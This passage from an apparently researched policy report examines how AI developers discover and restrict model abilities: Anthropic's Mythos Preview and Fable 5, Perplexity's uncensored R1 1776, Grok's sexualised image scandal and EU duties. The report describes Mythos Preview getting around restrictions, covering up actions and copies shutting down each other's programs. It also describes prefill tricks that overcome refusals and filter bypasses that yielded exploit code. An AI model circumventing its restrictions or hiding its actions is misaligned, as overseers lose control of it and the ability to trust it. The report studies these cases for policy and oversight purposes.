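Dividing 3 by the rate gives almost the same answer. For other rates:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1% |

Some of the behaviour that worried Anthropic was rarer than one in 100,000. For example, it found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million of the Claude Code transcripts it monitored. Its entire assessment of the model's behaviour, including work outside the 24-hour review, produced tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. Completing 300,000 hour-long sessions in a day would mean running 12,500 at once.

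The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every instance of the behaviour. If their monitor detects only half, they need about 600,000 sessions.

A more serious problem is that the behaviour may depend on the situation. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that the task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked its work. Suppose such a situation arises in one session in 1,000 and the model misbehaves in one in 100 of those sessions, for an overall rate of one in 100,000. Testers who deliberately create the situation need 299 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, but testers who never create it could run any number of sessions without seeing it.

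A developer that knows what to look for can therefore find rare behaviour with fairly little effort. Anthropic has since added tests for reckless actions of this kind. But before the incidents it did not know which situations to recreate, and use by many different people is a good way to find out.

### Surprise or successful warning?

There is strong evidence that Anthropic was surprised, some of it from the company itself. Anthropic writes that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first released the early versions internally, and that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". The model had passed a new review designed for this stage. Some outside pilot users also received early versions before Anthropic had made its most effective changes to training, although these users reported no serious incidents.

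However, Anthropic noticed the model's general strength early enough to add a safety check, and found its hacking skill early enough to change the release plans. The company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public. The final version behaved much better than the early ones because the company was still training the model when the incidents occurred.

Anthropic learned about the model's hacking capability before the public could use the model, but learned about its tendency to act recklessly only after staff had connected it to the company's own systems.

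Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's hacking ability partly because it already had a team that regularly tested its models for this skill, and because a successful attack on a program is easy to verify. There is probably no such team for most of the things that a national or state law might prohibit. If Mythos Preview had improved as much and as unexpectedly at predicting which defendants would reoffend, for example, Anthropic might well have released it without noticing.

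Once Anthropic knew about the skill, it restricted who could use the model, so it didn't have to remove the skill from the weights. Nine weeks later, it released a stronger model in two versions with the same weights. The public version, Fable 5, has filters that detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners, doesn't have those filters. Anthropic divided the versions by type of customer, not by country, but they show that a company can respond to a late discovery without repeating pretraining.

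### Testing later models

Anthropic tests models throughout post-training, and did so with Mythos Preview. It can repeat automated tests on successive snapshots, but tests that involve people take so long that they have to start before the model is finished. Biology experts therefore worked with an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview that lacked some of the safety training. Anthropic then used automated tests to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model in the relevant areas. That comparison is less informative when both versions score near the maximum.

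The main change in timing was the review before internal use. Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models and that it should rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot.

Some of the most useful evidence is also arriving later. By September, Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills had become too easy, and Anthropic did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, which it could collect only once a fairly complete version existed. METR, a research group that tests whether AI can do long tasks independently, had access to the model for ten working days. It concluded, partly from information Anthropic supplied, that Mythos 5.1 probably could not automate leading AI research projects lasting several weeks.

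Later models produced fewer surprises of the same kind. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview and that feedback from early users contained nothing completely new. Mythos 5 still got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview. In one novel incident, several copies of the model that were sharing a workspace by mistake began shutting down one another's programs. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new worrying tendencies.

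In August, however, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low", from "very low", because newly disclosed incidents in tests of hacking ability had made it less certain of its earlier judgement.

Anthropic uses a set of risk thresholds to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. One of them concerns a model that can run a deceptive influence campaign almost entirely by itself. The September system card also reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with this threshold. But the test seemed to have become too easy, and its targets were simulated people, so Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. It released the model without knowing for certain whether the model had reached the threshold.

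Unreleased models have also surprised developers at OpenAI. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe recent breakthroughs that shocked researchers at both companies, and unreleased models that staff struggle to control in internal tests. The sources do not give a stage-by-stage record like the one for Mythos Preview, but some of the abilities are public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

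An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. A company that takes precautions before pretraining has no model to test, so it has to rely on forecasts of what the model might be able to do.

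## R1 1776: adapting a finished model to another country

In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Perplexity finished the work within about a month of R1's release, without repeating pretraining. The case shows how much a company can change in a finished model that somebody else pretrained, and what it can miss. It isn't strictly a case of compliance, because no American law required the change.

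### What China requires of a chatbot

In China, a company has to file a generative AI service with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Companies had filed 1,245 services by the end of October 2026, according to a notice from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a separate registration for products that run on a model already on the list.

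The detailed requirements are in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others range from invading someone's privacy to giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

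The safety assessment uses three banks of test questions:

| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that might lead to risky answers | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | The model refuses at most 5% |

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and 300 from each of the others. The questions the model should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that changed the subject whenever Chinese politics came up would fail.

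None of these pass marks depends on how capable the model is. A developer could write the questions before pretraining starts and run them on trial versions of the model long before release. The requirements do change, though. Companies must update the question banks at least once a month, and there are new rules for particular products, such as a set for human-like AI companions that took effect in July 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*).

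It is unclear how strictly the authorities enforce these requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, questions how strictly they enforce the more demanding parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, but R1 came out before it. The guidance at the time was the February 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, available in English from AGORA. It also covered the training data, the model and the safety measures around it.

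### Refusals in the weights

Some of the Chinese requirements apply to the online service and others to the model. The company running the service has to check what users type, for example with keyword lists, and suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it on their own computer avoids these checks, but the model still refuses whatever DeepSeek trained it to refuse.

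In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to find all the topics that a model refuses to discuss. They studied a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama model on R1's answers. The original Llama answered questions about Taiwan, human rights and censorship that DeepSeek's version refused, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training and not from Llama's pretraining.

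To find refused topics, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let the model continue. They then had it write six requests about each new topic and answer them. If it refused at least half, they counted the topic as refused and used it to search for more.

They first tried this method on a model whose safety training data are public, and it found 83% of the 36 topics that the developers had trained the model to refuse. Simply asking the model for a list found nearly as many, 77%. On DeepSeek's model, however, asking for a list missed the Chinese political topics.

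When DeepSeek's model refused to answer, it almost always skipped its usual reasoning and apologized. When Rager and colleagues started the reasoning for it with "I know that," the model gave a detailed account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The information was still in the weights, but DeepSeek had trained the model to withhold it.

### How Perplexity retrained the model

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier, a program that recognises text about those topics in several languages, and used it to find 40,000 relevant prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that these prompts came from users and that Perplexity also gathered factual answers. The company trained R1 on the pairs of prompts and answers, much as other developers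 do in the first step of post-training.

The news site eWeek gives both models' answers to a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis and mentioned that China might retaliate with tariffs, export bans or cyberattacks.

To check its work, Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 test examples in several languages, and used both people and language models to judge whether an answer was evasive or sanitised. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page for the full model with 671 billion weights, reports that its reasoning was on a par with the original's. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives exact scores for the smaller version:

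| Test | DeepSeek's version | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive or sanitised answers about China | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.2 | 65.05 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 |

If the first row is a percentage of about 1,000 answers, only two were still evasive. None of the other scores in the table changed by more than 0.3 points, and the average on Perplexity's internal tests rose from 47.64 to 48.4. Perplexity therefore seems to have changed one tendency without much effect on the model's capabilities. But the first row measures only evasion, so a model could score well on it and still get some answers about Taiwan wrong.

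### The refusals come back

Rager and colleagues ran their search on Perplexity's smaller model too. At full precision, the model refused none of the Chinese political topics. But when they compressed it, the model refused ten groups of these topics. Asked about Tiananmen Square, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and apologised, as DeepSeek's version had.

This had happened to paying customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision model but was running a compressed one for API users. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

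This kind of compression, called quantization, saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. The full-precision version uses 16 bits per weight, while the compressed one uses 8, which allow only 256 different values. Suppose the permitted values in one part of the model are 0.01 apart. If retraining moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, compression rounds it back to 0.50 and the change disappears. If retraining moved another weight from 0.504 to 0.507, compression rounds it up to 0.51, a bigger change than Perplexity made.

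Over billions of weights, most of these rounding errors cancel out, which is why compressed models usually remain good at maths. But small errors can more easily change the result when two options are almost equally likely. For example, the retrained model might give "Okay" a 55% chance of being the first word of its answer and "Sorry" a 45% chance. If the system always picks the more likely word, the model will never refuse, but it will always refuse if rounding errors reverse the two probabilities.

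This fits what Rager and colleagues saw, though they did not test whether it was the cause. The old habit of skipping the reasoning and apologising returned as a whole, which suggests that Perplexity's training had suppressed the habit without erasing it. A score of 0.2 doesn't measure how easily the new behaviour could give way. The same goes for DeepSeek's refusals, which three words at the start of the reasoning could overcome.

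Perplexity would probably have found the problem if it had put its test questions to the version its customers were using. The researchers present the episode as evidence that an open-ended search can find things that a fixed set of questions misses. That is probably true in general, but this case doesn't show it, because their own search also found no political refusals in the full-precision model.

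A developer that trains a model to follow a local rule should therefore repeat the test after every later change, even one meant only to save money.

### Six places to adapt a model

R1 1776 is an example of adaptation through post-training. A developer can also act earlier or later:

| Where the change happens | What the developer must know first | How quickly it can change | What it cannot fix |
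|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Which data the rule forbids, or which data would teach a forbidden ability | Weeks to months, with a new training run | Things the model can work out from permitted data |
| Post-training | Which requests the model should answer or refuse | Days to weeks | Knowledge that remains in the weights |
| Small add-on weights | The same, and which base model they will be attached to | Days to weeks to train, moments to swap | Whatever the base model has already learned |
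| Standing instructions | The rule, in plain words | Minutes | Users who persuade the model to ignore them |
| Input and output filters | How to recognise forbidden content | Hours for a keyword, longer for a classifier | Disguised requests, and copies that run without the filter |
| Blocking by location | Where the user is | Minutes to hours | Users who hide their location, and weights that people have already downloaded |

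The Chinese standard relies heavily on controlling the pretraining data. A company has to sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then has to filter everything it collects, and at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 items must pass a manual check. Like LLM-jp's licence checks, these checks can be done before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Leaving out the data that would give a model a dangerous ability is much harder, because the developer has to predict which data those are.

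Small add-on weights let a company keep one base model and attach a different set of changes in each country. The usual kind is a low-rank adapter. A large model stores most of its weights in big tables called matrices, and the adapter leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The number 16 is called the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. An adapter works only with the W it was made for, so a new base model needs new adapters. Someone who has the weights can also remove the adapter.

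Standing instructions are text that the company puts in front of every conversation, such as an order not to give advice on voting. They are the easiest thing to change, and a company can write different ones for each country. But everything else in the conversation also influences the model and can weaken the instructions' effect.

Filters are also quick to update. The Chinese standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. For models that run on a phone, it requires a review of the model's answers on the phone itself, with regular keyword updates whenever the phone is online. A company can therefore include a filter with a model that runs on a device, as long as the company controls that device.

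But a filter can't always make a model compliant. China's 90% pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any other processing. A foreign company whose model failed this test would have to retrain it, no matter how good the company's filters were. The wording of a rule can therefore require developers to make changes at an earlier and slower stage.

DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse questions on a topic, and Perplexity trained it to answer them. To do this, neither company needed to know how good the model would be at anything. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in the last week of training can still use filters and location blocking if it hasn't published the weights.

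### Can pretraining be divided?

Pretraining, the most important stage, generally can't be adapted to local law in an ordinary model. It mixes all the data into one set of weights, so a company can't take out the part that is illegal in France and leave the rest. But the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made Olmo, has built models that make this possible.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started with a model of 7 billion weights that they had trained on a trillion tokens of public text. They then made seven extra modules, each from a different collection, such as news, Reddit posts or mathematics. To make a module, they copied part of each layer of the public model and trained only the copy, on 50 billion tokens from one collection. Because the rest of the public model stayed fixed, every module learned to work with the same model, and the collections' owners did not have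 to share data with each other.

In the combined model, a component called a router decides which modules process each piece of text. It calculates a score for every module:

score = r · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the piece of text inside the model, and r is a similar list that represents the module's subject. The score is high when the two lists match. The number b slightly lowers the scores of the added modules, which would never have learned to compete with one another without it. The four modules with the highest scores process the piece of text.

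To leave out the news, a developer deletes the news module and its r. The news articles affected no other weights, so this removes the articles' influence completely. Perplexity's retraining did not guarantee that R1's refusals were completely gone. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and scored about the same on unrelated tasks.

The full model has 37 billion weights and averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. (That is an improvement of about 24%, although the paper's summary puts it at 41%.) In a smaller experiment with four modules, the researchers also trained an ordinary model on all the data together:

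| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Separate modules | 47.8 |
| Everything together, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| Everything together, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart therefore lowered the score by nearly 4 points compared with a model that had seen all of it, but that model took twice as much computing to train. The modular design also takes more computing to run, with a three-module version needing 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary Olmo model.

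FlexOlmo suits laws about data quite well. A company could train one module on text that is legal to use in Japan but not elsewhere, and include it only in Japan. A hospital could train a module without its records leaving the building, though a little of their content may leak through the weights. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 maths documents from its training data, it reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them.

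Leaving out modules can help a developer comply with a law about abilities if the ability comes from a separate body of data. FlexOlmo's public model scored 8.2 on maths and 1.1 on programming, while the full model scored 48.5 and 17.2, so leaving out the relevant modules would probably remove most of these skills. But Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, which nobody could have put in a separate module. FlexOlmo's developers also have to decide what goes into each module before they train it, when they know least about what the model will be able to do.

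Ai2 has since tried letting the divisions form by themselves. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 128 small modules and made each document use only a limited group of them. Documents on similar subjects came to use similar groups, though nobody had labelled the subjects. With only the most relevant quarter of its modules, the model lost about 1 percentage point on exam questions, and with an eighth it lost about 3. A model of the same design trained in the ordinary way lost about 10 and 15 points respectively.

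This is useful for running a small maths model on a cheap computer, but it doesn't show that a developer could remove a model's ability to do maths. A regulator would want to know how badly the model did without the relevant modules, but Wang and colleagues measured its performance with them. EMO also lacks FlexOlmo's guarantee, because none of its modules belongs to a single dataset.

A third Ai2 project is better suited to tendencies. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate modules for maths, programming, using software tools and safety, each with its own post-training. Adding the safety module raised the model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and hardly affected maths or programming. The same model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for one retrained on everything. The fully retrained model scored lower on safety,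 at 90.4, perhaps because later training in maths and programming had weakened some of its earlier safety training.

A company could presumably make a module of this kind for each country's content rules and swap them as needed, although the researchers did not try that. The company would have to test every combination, because the modules are not fully separate. Reinforcement learning worked only when it could also change the shared parts of the model, which the team then averaged across the modules. Deleting a module would therefore leave traces of its training in the shared parts.

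The closest example of a national version so far comes from Denmark. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how researchers in the Danish Foundation Models project replaced most of FlexOlmo's full-sized modules with low-rank adapters. Their best version outperformed a model with full-sized modules while using less than a third of the weights. The researchers want people to be able to download only the languages and subjects they need. The wider project designs its models to comply with the EU's AI Act and data protection law (GDPR).

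All these models are small by commercial standards, and no leading company has said that it divides its training by country. The method that Morrison and colleagues used also requires retraining every module for each new base model, so a company that replaced its base model twice a year would have to retrain each country's module twice a year.

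## Grok and Claude Fable 5: restrictions imposed after release

A company can restrict a model after releasing it by changing who can use which features. In January 2026, the social network X stopped its chatbot Grok from making certain images in countries where they were illegal. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone.

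### What people did with Grok

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on Musk's social network X, on its own website and in a separate app. On X, anyone could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and ask for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly. Michigan Public (2026) reports that people began doing this in large numbers in late December 2025, with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Grok fulfilled many of the requests, though not all, and some users got it to produce nudes.

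At the peak in early January, people used Grok to make sexualized images thousands of times an hour, according to *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women (Computer Weekly, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

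Governments reacted unusually fast. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines blocked Grok. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent such images, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter.

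### What X blocked, and where

X first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Fortune (2026) reported on 9 January. The limit only stopped free users from making requests in public replies. TechSpot (2026) found that they could still edit images elsewhere on X, and that nothing had changed in the separate Grok app.

On 14 January, X announced two stronger measures in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. X also introduced a geoblock, a restriction based on the user's location, on generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X did not list those jurisdictions, but TechSpot names the UK as one.

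Such a list is hard to maintain. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime in the UK, but Ofcom notes that creating or requesting one would not become a crime until 6 February. For three weeks after X's announcement, whether a British user's intimate image of an adult was legal could therefore depend on whether the user went on to share it, which X could not know when Grok made it.

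### Did the blocks work?

The flood of public images on X subsided, but people could still get Grok to make them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that users were generating swimwear images of real people in the UK, France and Belgium the morning after the announcement. Free users could still edit images on X that afternoon (Washington Times, 2026). LBC reports that when *Guardian* reporters tried the separate Grok Imagine tool, it turned photos of clothed women into videos of them undressing. AI Forensics also found that users could get round the limits on X by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine instead (Desmarais, 2026).

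Reuters ran the most systematic test, reported in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned it that the person in the photo was especially vulnerable. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). If Grok had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were given the same or nearly the same requests and refused them all.

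Together with the other tests, the Reuters figures show that X's measures left large gaps. The figures don't isolate the geoblock's effect, because they combine the two countries and some of the images may have been legal in the US.

Locating users was probably a smaller problem than recognising the forbidden images. To block a kind of image in one country, a company has to identify both the user's country and the image. If it gets the country right for 99% of users and its filter recognises 70% of the forbidden images, the block stops about 69% of them (0.99 × 0.70). Perfect location data would raise that to 70%, while a filter that caught 95% would raise it to 94%. The company also has to apply the block to every route to the model, and X's announcement covered only the Grok account and the version of Grok inside X.

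British law had a similar gap. Ofcom explained in February that the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, as well as pornography. Ofcom could investigate X for spreading the images, but not the standalone Grok service for creating illegal ones.

### A known ability with weak limits

X and xAI almost certainly knew Grok could make such images. Lawfare reports that Grok's image features were already producing nonconsensual sexual images in August 2024. In February 2025, Musk invited users to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post" ("not safe for work"). That summer, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content.

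*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found that xAI had embraced sexual material and ignored internal warnings. According to the summary in heise online's *Media report*, safety teams at X repeatedly told managers that users might make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, only two or three people at xAI worked on preventing such serious harm, compared with several dozen at competitors such as OpenAI.

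EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three risk assessment reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

According to a statement in Grok's defence quoted by Taylor Wessing, the chatbot's operating principle is to obey the laws of any given country or state, and its failures result from "adversarial hacking" of prompts. Such hacking may explain some of the worst images, but it doesn't explain why Grok complied with a plain request to put a stranger in a bikini, or why it kept complying when Reuters reporters told it that the person pictured objected.

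X may not have foreseen how quickly the requests would become a craze. But the model's ability wasn't a surprise, and X's own staff had warned about similar misuse.

The official investigations have taken much longer than it took to impose the restrictions. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed its investigation in October to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. That investigation and the European Commission's both remain open.

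### Fable 5: from launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get past Fable 5's filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It also warned that ruling one out was probably impossible, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one.

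At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that evening but kept its other models running. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not asked for a general shutdown.

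The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. On 30 June, it lifted the export controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence to export them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

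### How serious was the bypass?

The government's letter cited national security without giving details, so most of what is public about its reasons comes from Anthropic. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

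Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. It repeated the work with other models and found that its own weaker Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

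Still, the government had some reason to worry about a small gap in the model's safeguards. Anthropic had said that the model's hacking ability could cause serious damage without safeguards, so its case for a public release depended on them. A harmless result from one bypass doesn't prove that the next will be harmless too. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

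Anthropic's best answer is that it had left a margin for error. For example, a filter might give each request a danger score from 0 to 100, with real harm starting at 60, and the company might block everything above 20. The filter would refuse many harmless requests, and users would complain. But if someone found a trick that lowered every score by 15, a harmless request at 30 would get through, while a dangerous one at 70 would still score 55 and the filter would block it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the filter. The argument is sound as long as the technique has a similarly small effect on dangerous requests, which outsiders can't check from the published account.

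The reversal doesn't show who was right. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, which suggests that the danger was small. But Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and refuses harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

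Some people suspected other motives. Kahn notes that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

### Location and nationality

X could try to obey different countries' laws because a website can estimate where its users are. Every device reaches the internet through an IP address, a number that usually comes from a block held by the user's internet provider. Databases match these blocks to countries, so the company looks up each user's number and applies that country's rules. Users can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country, but most don't.

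An IP address contains no information about nationality. If Anthropic had simply blocked every country except the United States, it would have treated half of these users wrongly:

| User | With a block outside the US | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Boston | Has access | May have access |
| French citizen in Boston | Has access | May not have access |
| US citizen in Paris | No access | May have access |
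| French citizen in Paris | No access | May not have access |

Giving access to a French citizen in Boston would have broken the order, while wrongly blocking an American in Paris would only have lost Anthropic a customer. US export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. An employer can follow this rule for its own staff because it knows who they are. A company that sells to the public usually knows only a customer's email address and payment card, and neither proves citizenship.

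This is even harder with business customers. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's foreign employees might use the model through a coding tool or an automated program, without logging in to Anthropic's service. Anthropic could identify the company's account but not the person making the request, so each customer would have to check its own staff and contractors.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic writes that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Given several months, the company could probably have built a system to check passports, as banks do, but at considerable cost and with many users refusing to take part.

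The duty Ofcom enforces also leaves more room for error than the June order did. Ofcom is investigating whether X did enough to assess and reduce a risk, and a company can meet that kind of duty even if some people evade its block. The June order covered every foreign national, and a check that wrongly admitted one in a thousand would have let in 100,000 out of every 100 million. If the government had ordered Anthropic to block access from abroad and accepted the usual evasion through VPNs, the company could probably have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in the United States.

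### Would earlier discovery have helped?

X and xAI probably restricted Grok late because they lacked the will to act, more than because they did not know what it could do. They had more than a year of warnings before the surge in December, and a few dozen plain requests like the ones Reuters made would have shown how readily Grok obeyed. X announced its main restrictions nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, and it could have introduced them before the surge began. Better blocks on every version of Grok might have taken longer, but competitors had already made their chatbots refuse such requests.

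Earlier discovery might have made more difference to Fable 5. Anthropic had known about the hacking ability since it tested Mythos Preview in the spring, and had designed the public version with that ability in mind. Only the particular bypass was new. Anthropic had a filter against the bypass within 18 days, so if Amazon's researchers had found it in May, Fable 5 could have launched with that filter and this order might never have come.

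That would have removed one reason for an order, but not the risk of another. Anthropic expects people to keep finding narrow bypasses, and the government had not said how serious a bypass must be before it acts. The company has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score bypasses by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them. An agreed threshold might have prevented the shutdown even if the discovery had come on the same day.

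Nor would finding the bypass earlier have told Anthropic which of its users were American. For that, it needed advance notice of the rule.

Anthropic has now promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before a broad release. If officials find a problem, they and Anthropic can argue about it before millions of people depend on the model. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That kind of restriction is easier to follow because the company approves each customer before giving access.

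## The European Union: duties before release and separate versions

Developers know their duties under the European Union's AI Act in advance, unlike those under the US order of June 2026, which took effect immediately. Some of the Act's duties begin before a model exists. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

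The EU had amended the Act shortly before. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and included later dates for the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. The duties most relevant here are in Articles 51 to 55, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their current wording.

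### What a company has to do, and when

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission points out, in guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that companies allocate computing power to large runs well in advance. They can therefore usually tell before training starts whether they will pass the threshold.

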